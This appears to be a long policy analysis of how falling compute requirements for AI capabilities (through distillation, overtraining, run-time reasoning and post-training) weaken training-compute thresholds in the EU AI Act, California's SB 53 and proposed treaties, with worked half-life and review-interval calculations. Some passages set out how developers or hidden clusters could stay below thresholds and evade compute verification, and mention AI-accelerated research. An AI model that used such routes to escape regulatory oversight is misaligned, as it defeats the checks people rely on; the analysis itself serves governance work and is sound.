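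Gundlach and colleagues cite as outside support an experiment on energy efficiency that found a 3.1-fold gain from 2023 to 2025 with hardware held constant. Over two years, that is a gain of about 1.8-fold a year, or a half-life of 15 months, which suggests slower progress than their own estimate.

Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition drives the price down. Most of that premium should be gone after two years, so the 4.7-fold annual decline in their figures from then on should be closer to the technical rate. The same 30% hardware correction reduces it to 3.3-fold. The match with the estimate of about threefold could be a coincidence, since technical progress may itself be slower at older levels of capability, but it makes that estimate more believable.

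### What the price trend can tell a regulator

A price trend can be used to estimate how soon a capability will be cheap to use. Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can do a complex piece of software work for $50,000. The price would fall to $500 in two years if it dropped 10-fold a year, and in nearly three years if it dropped 5-fold a year.

A regulator who wants to know when individuals could afford to misuse a capability should use the 5- to 13-fold range for the uncorrected price, because buyers benefit from cheaper chips and lower profit margins as much as from better algorithms. The regulator should also expect the price to fall fastest soon after the capability first appears. The threefold figure suits a group that owns a fixed set of chips and cannot buy more. After a year of threefold progress, those chips can complete three times as many tasks.

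Neither rate is sure to last. Epoch AI expects that models below some minimum size will lack strong general abilities however well developers distill them. It also notes that heavily distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, which would mean that benchmarks overstate how fast the price falls. While existing capabilities got cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most capable models on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

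## Why a fall in running costs does not give the half-life of a training threshold

Running a dense model with P parameters takes about 2P operations per token, and training it on D tokens takes about 6PD. Dividing the second figure by the first gives

training compute = 3D × running compute per token

Suppose running compute per token falls by a factor r(run) each year, while developers increase the number of training tokens by a factor g(D). Training compute then falls by

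r(training) = r(run) / g(D)

A price trend gives only r(run), and only after an analyst has removed the effects of profit margins, cheaper chips and better utilisation. It does not give the number of training tokens, which can change the answer completely. The table assumes that running compute per token falls by a factor of three each year, close to the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues.

| Training tokens, year on year | Training compute, year on year | Half-life (months) |
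|---|---|---|
| Fall threefold | Falls 9-fold | 3.8 |
| Stay the same | Falls 3-fold | 7.6 |
| Double | Falls 1.5-fold | 20.5 |
| Triple | Stays the same | None |
| Quadruple | Rises by a third | None |

Anyone who treats the price trend as a training trend assumes that the number of training tokens stays the same. If developers keep a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, smaller models are also trained on less text, and a threshold weakens twice as fast as the price falls. If they train smaller models on more and more text, it weakens more slowly or not at all.

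### Overtraining

Developers do train small models on more text than is compute-optimal, because a company that expects to answer billions of questions saves more on running the model than it loses on training it. A scaling law shows how much extra training this takes. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the law behind the Chinchilla rule and obtained

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / P^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

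The first term is the loss that remains however large the model is. The second shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the third shrinks as the model is trained on more text.

Chinchilla itself, a model from 2022, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values the second term is 0.0815 and the third is 0.0752, so the predicted loss is 1.974. Halving the number of parameters multiplies the second term by 2^0.3478, or 1.27, which raises it by 0.0222. To keep the loss the same, the third term must fall by 0.0222 to 0.0530, which takes 2.6 times as many tokens. Training half the parameters on 2.6 times the tokens takes 1.3 times the compute.

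| Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Training compute (FLOP) | Training compute relative to Chinchilla | Running compute per token relative to Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1.4 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1 | 1 |
| 35 | 3.6 | 7.7 × 10^23 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 17.5 | 29 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 5.2 | 0.25 |

Overtraining makes a half-life based on prices too short for a training threshold. Suppose a company sells the 70-billion-parameter model one year and the 17.5-billion-parameter model the next, with no improvement in its algorithms or data. The price of the same quality falls fourfold in a year, which gives a half-life of six months. But the least training compute that reaches this loss is still about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so a threshold has lost none of its coverage.

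The smaller model took 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so an analyst who estimated the half-life only from the training compute of released models would think the requirement had risen fivefold, or at least had not fallen. A developer who wanted to stay below a threshold could train the larger model instead and accept its higher running costs.

Overtraining can explain only a limited amount of a price decline. According to the formula, a model with fewer than about 10.7 billion parameters cannot match Chinchilla on any amount of text, so overtraining could cut running compute by a factor of 6.5 at most. The supply of text would run short well before that limit. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens for the world's total stock, and the 17.5-billion-parameter model, which cuts running compute fourfold, would already need a tenth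 of it. On a logarithmic scale, a fourfold saving is about a quarter of the 280-fold fall in the price of GPT-3.5's performance, so most of that fall needs another explanation.

These figures depend heavily on the constants. In the fit published by Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained Chinchilla, the 35-billion-parameter model would need 8% less training compute than Chinchilla, and the 17.5-billion-parameter model only 1.2 times as much as Chinchilla. That fit implies an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, but the team trained Chinchilla on 20, and their two other methods also gave about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to rounded figures and an optimisation program that stopped too early, and the original team confirmed that the program had stopped too early. The corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter.

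Even the corrected formula has to be extrapolated here. Besiroglu's team recovered data on 240 training runs from the colours and positions of dots in a published graph, and none of the original runs used more than 500 billion tokens. The example with 29 trillion uses almost sixty times as many. *Skaling* (2026) tests how well such formulas predict runs outside the range used to fit them. On one collection of runs, the Chinchilla formula's error when extrapolated to more tokens was more than twice that of a newer formula. The estimate that halving the model takes 1.3 times the training compute is therefore more believable than the estimate that quartering it takes five times.

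### Distillation

Distillation lowers both the running cost and the compute of the final training run, but neither the student model's price nor its own training run includes the compute used to train the teacher model.

Suppose the teacher in the earlier example, trained with 10^26 FLOP, was the first model to reach some capability, and its student matched it a year later.

| Compute counted for the student | FLOP | Reduction from 10^26 | Half-life (months) |
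|---|---|---|---|
| Its own training run | 3 × 10^24 | 33-fold | 2.4 |
| Also the teacher's writing | 5 × 10^24 | 20-fold | 2.8 |
| Also a twentieth of the teacher's training | 1.0 × 10^25 | 10-fold | 3.6 |
| Also all of the teacher's training | 1.05 × 10^26 | None | None |

Dividing the teacher's training compute among twenty students makes sense for an economist who wants to know how much compute the whole industry uses per model. The result is less useful to a regulator, because no developer has to supply that amount.

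A developer with access to the teacher needs only 5 × 10^24 FLOP, because someone else has already trained the teacher, and the relevant half-life is 2.8 months. If the developer buys the teacher's text through an ordinary subscription, 2 × 10^24 of those FLOP run on another company's chips, so an inspector watching the developer's data centre sees only the other 3 × 10^24.

A developer without access to a teacher model has to train one first or do without. Distillation does not reduce the compute needed to train the first capable model, so this developer's half-life depends only on better algorithms and data. Prices fall partly because companies sell distilled models, so a half-life based on those prices is too short for an isolated project. The whole-chain figure isn't a forecast for such a project either, because it leaves out other improvements and shows only that distillation by itself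 saves no compute.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on technology in China, roughly estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the leaders' work so closely. It relies partly on a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, which on past trends should give them a lead of 13 months, and the institute estimates that distillation reduces this lead by about six and a half months. If each month of lead corresponds to the same proportional difference in compute, halving the lead through distillation would be equivalent to having about four times as much compute (the square root of 16).

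That is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the 16-fold figure compares companies' total compute, most of which doesn't go into any single training run, and the institute had little evidence on how much distillation helps. ChinaTalk suspects that followers' total advantage is larger, because they also buy last year's training data cheaply, hear about ideas that work, and sometimes steal secrets.

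A fourfold saving from distillation lowers the compute requirement once, without changing how fast it falls afterwards. Suppose other progress cuts the compute needed threefold a year, and distillation spreads through the industry within one year. During that year the requirement falls 12-fold, a half-life of 3.3 months. After that it falls threefold a year again, a half-life of 7.6 months, and developers with a teacher model continue to need a quarter of the compute that those without one need. An estimate based on the year of adoption would greatly overstate the later rate of decline.

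Access can also get worse. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers harvesting it. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic's early evidence suggests that this has cut harvested data by 90% to 99%, and OpenAI reports that its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If such measures removed the whole fourfold saving in a year of threefold progress, a follower would need a third more compute than before.

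I doubt they will remove all of it, and Anthropic itself expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding the model's reasoning gives the least protection in programming, where a customer can still see which files the model edits and which tests it runs, and can run the code to check the result.

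### Reasoning at run time

A developer can make up for less training by letting the finished model work longer on each question or make many attempts and keep the best.

Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can do a task using 10^15 FLOP. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP can also do it by working ten times as long, which uses 10^16 FLOP. The smaller training run saves 9 × 10^25 FLOP, but each task then takes an extra 9 × 10^15, so the larger model uses less compute in total only after ten billion tasks. A company with hundreds of millions of customers may reach that number, but a group that wants to carry out a few hundred cyberattacks will not. That group needs far less compute with the smaller model, which also falls below the thresholds in California and New York.

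If developers discovered this option over the course of a year, the training compute needed would fall tenfold, a half-life of 3.6 months, but the task would cost ten times as much to run. An analyst who tracked the cost per task would conclude that the capability was getting harder to obtain. Here the price trend makes the half-life look too long, the reverse of what overtraining does.

Training compute and running costs also changed differently between the two Alibaba models that Scher compared. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B cost about 11 times as much to test as Qwen2.5-72B, mostly because its answers were much longer, but it used about a tenth of the training compute. It scores higher and came out about seven and a half months later, so the fall in training compute implies a half-life of about 2.3 months.

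Between Qwen2.5-72B and the newer Qwen3-30B-A3B, the dollar cost of the tests rose 11-fold, while the operations used to write answers fell about threefold and the training compute about tenfold. The older model uses all of its 72 billion parameters for every token, whereas the newer one uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion. At two operations per active parameter for each token, writing the answers took about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP for the older model and about 3.6 × 10^17 for the newer one. These estimates leave out the work of reading the questions and processing earlier text in long answers. Including it would narrow the gap.

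Most of the tenfold saving in training seems to have come from better pretraining rather than longer answers. Scher also compared the two models before post-training, on a different set of tests, and found them very close. Reasoning then seems to have helped put the newer model ahead. He chose the pair because both were near the efficiency frontier when they came out, so they are a useful check on his trend but weak evidence about the average developer.

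Reasoning also encourages overtraining. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) examines how best to divide a fixed budget between training a model and sampling many answers from it. Each extra sample takes less compute on a smaller model, so the best choice is a small model trained on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. This finding held on eight tasks and after post-training. As people use more run-time compute, developers therefore have more reason to make models small. Smaller models shorten the apparent half-life while greater run-time compute lengthens it, and a price series alone cannot show how much each contributes.

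Caputo warned in January 2025 that reasoning models might escape the EU AI Act unless regulators interpreted its phrase about cumulative training compute quite broadly. The Commission now counts post-training compute, but this solves only part of the problem, because a customer who has a finished model reason for an hour is not training it.

### Post-training

Post-training can raise a model's capability without changing its size or how well it predicts text. Until recently outsiders could only guess how large this effect was at the leading companies. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code, as part of a proposal for shared limits. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic in December and set those losses beside scores from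 Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, lists the figures for each model:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss of 0.904 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 40%. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than all three but scores below o1 and o3. Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

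By the method of Ho and colleagues, a developer whose techniques had not changed would need about 250 times the training compute to gain 22 points if k is 0.168, the value they use, or about 70 times if k is 0.22, their alternative. Both figures assume that Anthropic's version of the index has the same scale as the public one, which seems roughly right, since Epoch AI gives o1 a score of 142.7 and o3 147.1. Both multiples are much larger than the tenfold gain that Epoch AI lists for early reasoning models. One likely reason is that the index leans toward the mathematics, science and coding problems on which reasoning helps most.

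An equal-loss experiment would show no progress between GPT-4o and o3, while a comparison of scores with pretraining compute alone would show a 250-fold gain. The actual gain depends on how much compute OpenAI used for post-training, which it has not published. If post-training took as much compute as pretraining, the gain falls to 125-fold. If it took nine times as much, the gain falls to 25-fold. Epoch AI has pointed out that training stages differ in how much capability they add per unit of compute, so a single total can hide a large change in the capability gained from that compute.

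A fall in the training requirement caused by better post-training may not show up in prices until someone distills the result into a smaller model. Reinforcement learning does not change the number of parameters, so the running compute per token stays the same, and the cost per task rises if the model learns to write longer answers.

The balance between the two stages also shifts over time. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reads OpenAI's graph as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. On this reading, nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. The loss falls quickly again from GPT-5.3 onward. A conversion from prices to training compute calibrated on 2024 and 2025 data would therefore be out of date in 2026.

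The graph may be unreliable. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. This matters for comparing GPT-4 with its successors, but much less for comparing GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which all came after the change. The amount of test text is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. Losses from different companies are even harder to compare, because each company uses its own test text. Microsoft avoided this problem by running its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's test, splitting the text the same way, and got a loss of 0.819.

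Anthropic's ceiling of 10^26 FLOP for most of its 2026 models includes post-training, according to a clarification that backslashN cites, but a ceiling for one year is not enough to estimate a trend.

### What prices can show

The best case for using prices is that a low one can reveal something definite about training compute, namely an upper limit on it.

In October 2024, Google sold Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, which matched GPT-3.5 on a test of general knowledge, for $0.07 per million tokens. Suppose Google's chips cost the equivalent of $2 per H100-hour and ran at 40% of peak speed. Then $0.07 bought about 5 × 10^16 FLOP, or 5 × 10^10 FLOP per token, enough for at most 25 billion active parameters. If Google used no more than 20 trillion training tokens, pretraining took at most 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

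The limit is loose, since the model's name suggests 8 billion parameters. It also fails if Google was selling at a loss, and it leaves out the compute used for post-training and for any teacher model. But it would be enough for a European regulator to conclude that a developer could reach this capability with a pretraining run well below 10^25 FLOP. A series of such limits shows by what date the requirement had fallen below a given level, but it doesn't give a half-life, because the true requirement may have been far lower all along.

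Prices come closest to giving a half-life when they cover a family of open-weight models with the same design, number of training tokens and answer length. Running compute and pretraining compute then fall at the same rate. If the number of training tokens instead shrinks in proportion to model size, the yearly fall in running compute has to be squared to get the fall in pretraining compute. Squaring the threefold estimate by Gundlach and colleagues gives ninefold a year. Its closeness to Ho's best guess of tenfold for training is probably a coincidence, because developers have been moving toward more training tokens per parameter.

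For models that differ in these ways, the conversion for pretraining is

r(training) = r(task) × g(n) / g(D)

Here r(task) is the yearly fall in the operations needed for one task, n is the number of tokens the model writes for it, and D is the number of training tokens. From the older Qwen model to the newer one, operations per task fell 3.4-fold while tokens written rose 7.1-fold, so operations per token fell about 24-fold. Training compute fell only about tenfold, so the newer model must have trained on roughly 2.4 times as many tokens (3.4 × 7.1 / 2.4 ≈ 10). This calculation does not use the price, which rose 11-fold.

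To turn a price series into a half-life for a threshold, an analyst would need:

1. The seller's margin, chip costs and utilisation, to turn dollars into operations.
2. The active parameters and the number of tokens per task, for each model in the series.
3. The number of training tokens, and an estimate of how much compute the developer could have saved by training a larger model on less text.
4. The compute used for post-training.
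5. The identity of any teacher, the compute used to generate its text, and whether other developers could get access to it.

Developers know most of this, but outsiders know very little. A regulator with the power to demand the list could work out the training compute from the second, third and fourth items, without needing the prices.

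## Using a half-life to set and review a threshold

Anyone drafting a compute threshold has to decide how low to set it and how soon to review it. Both are easy to calculate from a half-life. Choosing the half-life is harder, because estimates based on past years may not hold while the rule is in force.

### The crossing date

Suppose a model first reaches some capability with C0 FLOP, and a law applies from a lower number, T. With a half-life of h months, the compute requirement falls to T after

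t = h × log2(C0/T)

months. From this crossing date on, a developer can train a model with that capability and stay outside the rule. Take a capability that first needs 10^26 FLOP, and the 10^24 at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training. The requirement has to fall 100-fold, which is 6.64 halvings. The table gives the number of months for this and smaller gaps.

| C0/T | Half-life of 7.6 months | Half-life of 3 months | Half-life of 2 months |
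|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 25 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 20 | 13 |

With Ho's range of 2 to 12 months for the half-life, the 100-fold crossing would be between 13 months and more than six and a half years away. If T is higher than C0, the formula gives a negative number, which means the rule never covered the capability.

When the gap is this large, an error in C0 changes the estimated crossing date less than an error in h does. If the first model used four times as much compute as it needed, the crossing comes two half-lives earlier than estimated, however low the threshold is. At the slowest rate in the table, that is 15 months out of 50. If the half-life is three months but was estimated at 7.6, the crossing comes 30 months earlier than estimated.

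The first half-life begins when a developer first has the capability, which may be well before the public hears of it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three models Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 were still unreleased in early November. If the half-life is three months, the compute needed falls by more than half during a four-month wait before release.

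Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of about an order of magnitude, because developers may later find better ways to enhance a model they have already pretrained. This buffer makes sense if the half-life comes from equal-loss experiments, which leave out gains from post-training. A half-life from benchmark scores already includes those gains, so adding the full buffer would count some of them twice.

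### Review intervals and the power to amend

A threshold set at exactly C0 starts losing coverage at once, so a drafter who wants to cover a fixed capability has to set it lower. If T = C0/M, where M is the safety margin, the threshold holds for

h × log2(M)

months. A margin of two buys one half-life, and a margin of ten buys 3.3.

A new threshold has to be in force by the time the compute needed for the capability falls to the old one. If the margin is the compute needed when the threshold is set, divided by the threshold, it must be at least 2^(W/h). Here h is the half-life and W is the longest wait between a fall in the compute needed and an amended rule, including both the time between reviews and the time it takes to change the law.

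In the EU, the Commission amends the threshold by delegated act, which does not require a new law. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The AI Act sets no schedule for reviews, but Heim and Koessler think regulators should review a threshold at least every couple of months.

California's SB 53 gives no agency the power to change the compute threshold. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The legislature would then have to pass a bill to change the threshold, which could easily take until the following January.

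| Procedure | Longest wait (months) | Margin needed, half-life 7.6 months | Half-life 3 months | Half-life 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, checking every two months | 8 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| EU, checking once a year | 18 | 5 | 64 | 512 |
| California, yearly report and a year to legislate | 24 | 9 | 256 | 4,096 |

The EU rows allow six months for objections but no time for drafting, so they are optimistic. At the slowest rate, all three procedures are workable. With a three-month half-life, California would have to set its threshold at about 4 × 10^23 FLOP to keep covering a capability that takes 10^26 today. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 by May 2025, so a threshold that low would cover many harmless models.

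A regulator also has to notice that the requirement has fallen, which is difficult when models below the threshold go unreported. In the EU, the Commission treats most models above 10^23 FLOP that generate language or images as general-purpose models, and their providers, apart from some open-source ones, must record the training compute and disclose it on request. The Commission can therefore check models down to a hundredth of its main threshold, which is equivalent to looking 6.6 half-lives ahead. SB 53 has no lower tier, so California depends on outsiders' estimates. A light reporting duty well below the main threshold would remedy this.

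A review can lower a threshold by less than the fall in compute needed for a given capability. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall. If defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, or society gets better at coping, the same capability becomes less dangerous and the threshold can fall more slowly or even rise. Heim and Koessler also think the AI Act may rest on a misunderstanding in citing "increased hardware efficiency" as a reason to amend the threshold, since more efficient hardware doesn't reduce the compute needed for a capability.

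A legislature could avoid the wait by writing the half-life into the law, so that the threshold falls automatically. But if the half-life is wrong, the error grows every month. After two years, a schedule based on a half-life of 7.6 months will have cut the threshold ninefold. If the true half-life is three months, the compute needed for the capability will have fallen 256-fold, leaving the threshold 28 times too high. Correcting the schedule after one year would limit the error to about fivefold.

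### Projecting the rate

These calculations all assume a constant half-life, and recent evidence is against that. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A half-life fitted to earlier years would have been far too long for the years after.

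Progress may have accelerated again since then. In November 2026, after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the speed-up was 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research but stressed that this share was very uncertain.

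It would be natural to conclude that the half-life has halved. If training compute kept growing at its old pace, though, better methods had to supply the whole of the speed-up, and the half-life shrank by more than half. In the equation that Ho and colleagues use, a capability index rises each year by k × (ln g + ln r), where g is the yearly growth of compute and r the annual reduction factor. If that rise becomes s times as large while g stays the same, the new reduction factor is

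r(new) = r^s × g^(s−1)

With g at 4 and s at 2, an annual reduction of 3-fold becomes 36-fold, and one of 10-fold becomes 400-fold.

| Speed-up in capability growth | Half-life, if previously 7.6 months | Half-life, if previously 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

These figures are better for testing a rule than for predicting. They assume that a point on the index is worth as much compute now as it was for the Llama models from which Ho and colleagues derived k. They also apply to one company at the frontier, and the rest of the industry may lag further behind as that company speeds up. Vladimir Nesov, the forecaster whose model size estimates appeared earlier, guesses that new pretraining methods that became available in 2026 reduce the compute needed about threefold. Post-training would have to account for the remaining factor of about 12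 in a 36-fold gain, or about 130 in a 400-fold gain.

METR cautions that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

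Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap. Congress, unlike the public, could subpoena Anthropic for what it knows, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* supports a suggestion that it do so.

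Until someone does, a drafter can plan with two half-lives. The historical one gives a central estimate of the crossing date. A much shorter one, perhaps two months, should set the review interval, because wasting some staff time on an early review is better than leaving dangerous models uncovered until a late one.

### How an agreement can lengthen its own half-life

A treaty that limits compute also limits the experiments from which better algorithms come. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, borrow an equation from the economics of innovation:

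dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how many times further a given amount of training compute goes, and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ describes how much extra experiments help, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find. When E grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. A treaty that halved the growth rate of experimental compute would therefore double the half-life after a few months of adjustment. A 100-fold fall in the compute needed for a capability that would have taken 20 months would then take about 40.

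If a treaty stopped experimental compute from growing at all, progress would continue but keep slowing down. Solving the equation for a constant E gives

A(t)/A(0) = (1 + β × t × ln r)^(1/β)

where t is the number of years since the freeze and r is the annual reduction factor before it. With r at 3, the compute requirement would have fallen tenfold in 2.1 years without a freeze. With one, that takes 3.9 years if β is 0.5 and 8.2 years if β is 1. A 100-fold fall takes 16 or 90 years instead of 4.2. Nobody knows β well enough to choose between those numbers, but either would turn a stopgap into a lasting agreement.

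The result depends on the assumption that only compute limits research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a runaway acceleration in which AI researchers improve AI without more chips. They tested a different part of their model: whether increasing training compute brings longer tasks within reach at the same rate in two model families. The fit was good, but it provides no evidence about where algorithms come from.

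In an appendix they add research labour to the equation, with a share α of the total effect. If a treaty froze experimental compute while labour kept growing as before, progress would eventually run at α times its old rate, and the half-life would lengthen by a factor of 1/α. If α were one half, the half-life would only double. METR's finding makes a large α more plausible, because AI assistance is a form of labour and seems to have sped up Anthropic's research without faster growth in training compute. The treaty Barnett describes in *The Closing Window* would let people keep running existing models, so researchers would still have the AI assistance they have now.

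Past discoveries also suggest that a cap on compute would do less than the simplest version of the model implies. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute behind each original paper. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at the capacity of eight H100 chips, would still have allowed about half of them. A quarter took almost no operations to develop, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. MIRI's draft treaty requires approval only for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, so its compute rules alone would not have stopped that work.

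However, half of the innovations don't necessarily account for half of the progress. The catalogue doesn't weight innovations by how much compute each one saves, and the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured came overwhelmingly from two changes. It also leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work of proving that an idea holds up in large runs, so it understates the effect of a cap. On the other hand, researchers with little compute would learn to economise, which would weaken that effect. The compute used to develop new innovations has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that continues, the median will reach about 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and a cap would then block more innovations.

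Barnett recommends restricting research directly. Inspectors could do this by tracking the relatively few people able to advance the frontier and interviewing them regularly, though this would work much less well once AI systems can do the research themselves.

Drafters should be cautious about relying on any of this. When an agreement begins, companies will already have methods that they have not yet used in a finished model, and the old half-life will probably persist while those methods spread. It is safer to set the first threshold by the old rate and relax it later than to start with a looser threshold and tighten it, because governments can permit larger runs at any time but cannot take back algorithms that developers already know.

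### A test case: Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 McCandlish announced that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them much less. These included models that had advanced the frontier. According to IT之家, he warned that a 10^26 threshold may miss capable models. He added that relying on it had already left the Hugging Face incident, a hacking case involving OpenAI's AI agents, outside the rules.

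Anthropic had made a similar disclosure in February 2025, stating that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model either and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to 24 Канал's *Anthropic створила ШІ, який "вміє думати" у рази дешевше за конкурентів*.

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. If a capability needed exactly 10^26 FLOP then, leaving the threshold no margin, by December 2026 it would need about 3 × 10^25 FLOP if the half-life is 7.6 months, 4 × 10^24 if it is three months, and 8 × 10^23 if it is two. Anthropic's statement is consistent with all three half-lives because it gives only an upper limit. It does confirm the prediction that a threshold with no margin soon stops covering leading models.

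Anthropic supported SB 53 and described its 10^26 threshold as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

How long a threshold of 10^25 FLOP lasts depends on the half-life. Nesov's revised guess for the Claude Opus 4 series is about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. If Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, took that much and was the first model at its level, the compute needed to match it has to fall sevenfold, or 2.8 halvings, to reach the new threshold. With a half-life of 7.6 months, that happens in August 2027. With a half-life of three months, it happened in August 2026, and with two months, it happened in May 2026, before Anthropic made its proposal. A capability that needs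 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 would reach the threshold in January 2029, October 2027 or June 2027, respectively. Even the lower threshold therefore needs a review within months of taking effect, unless the slowest estimate is right.

The news also started an argument about treaties, with backslashN calling it really bad news for most proposed agreements that depend on verifying compute. backslashN singled out Plan A, a proposed framework to make algorithmic advances public on the grounds that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If strong models take less compute than the planners thought, unmonitored clusters will become dangerous sooner, or may be dangerous already.

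Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models, so its largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and this year's new methods reduce the compute needed about threefold, a developer would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it, and more to match the later Fable 5.2.

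Starting from Nesov's figure, the required compute would again fall to MIRI's 10^24 FLOP threshold in 50, 20 or 13 months, depending on the half-life. The treaty's limit on undeclared chips would last somewhat longer. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so a hidden cluster of that size could train an equivalent of Fable 5.0 in one year once the requirement had fallen 500-fold, which would take 68, 27 or 18 months. On these assumptions, there is still time for verification to work, but at the faster rates there is less time than it would take to negotiate most treaties.

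Another commenter in the same discussion concluded more narrowly that covert projects are easier than Plan A's designers assumed, so a pause can't last as long. The formula supports this. Nesov had overestimated the compute behind Opus 4 about fourfold, and planners who made the same mistake about a dangerous model would lose two half-lives, or 15, 6 or 4 months depending on the half-life used. Plan A's openness shortens the pause further, because publishing every advance keeps covert teams' methods up to date. If the half-life is three months, a team whose methods are six months out of date needs four times the minimum compute.

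### The pressure to raise thresholds

Falling compute requirements are a reason to lower thresholds, but the number of large models is also growing, which is a reason to raise them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the world's total AI compute, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes as in past years. In April 2025, about 30 public models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and two with more than 10^26.

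| Threshold (FLOP) | Models above it by the end of 2028, median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The number of new models above each threshold also grows from year to year. Epoch AI used a similar method and expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across its scenarios) and over 200 by 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to cope with large numbers of models or raise their thresholds.

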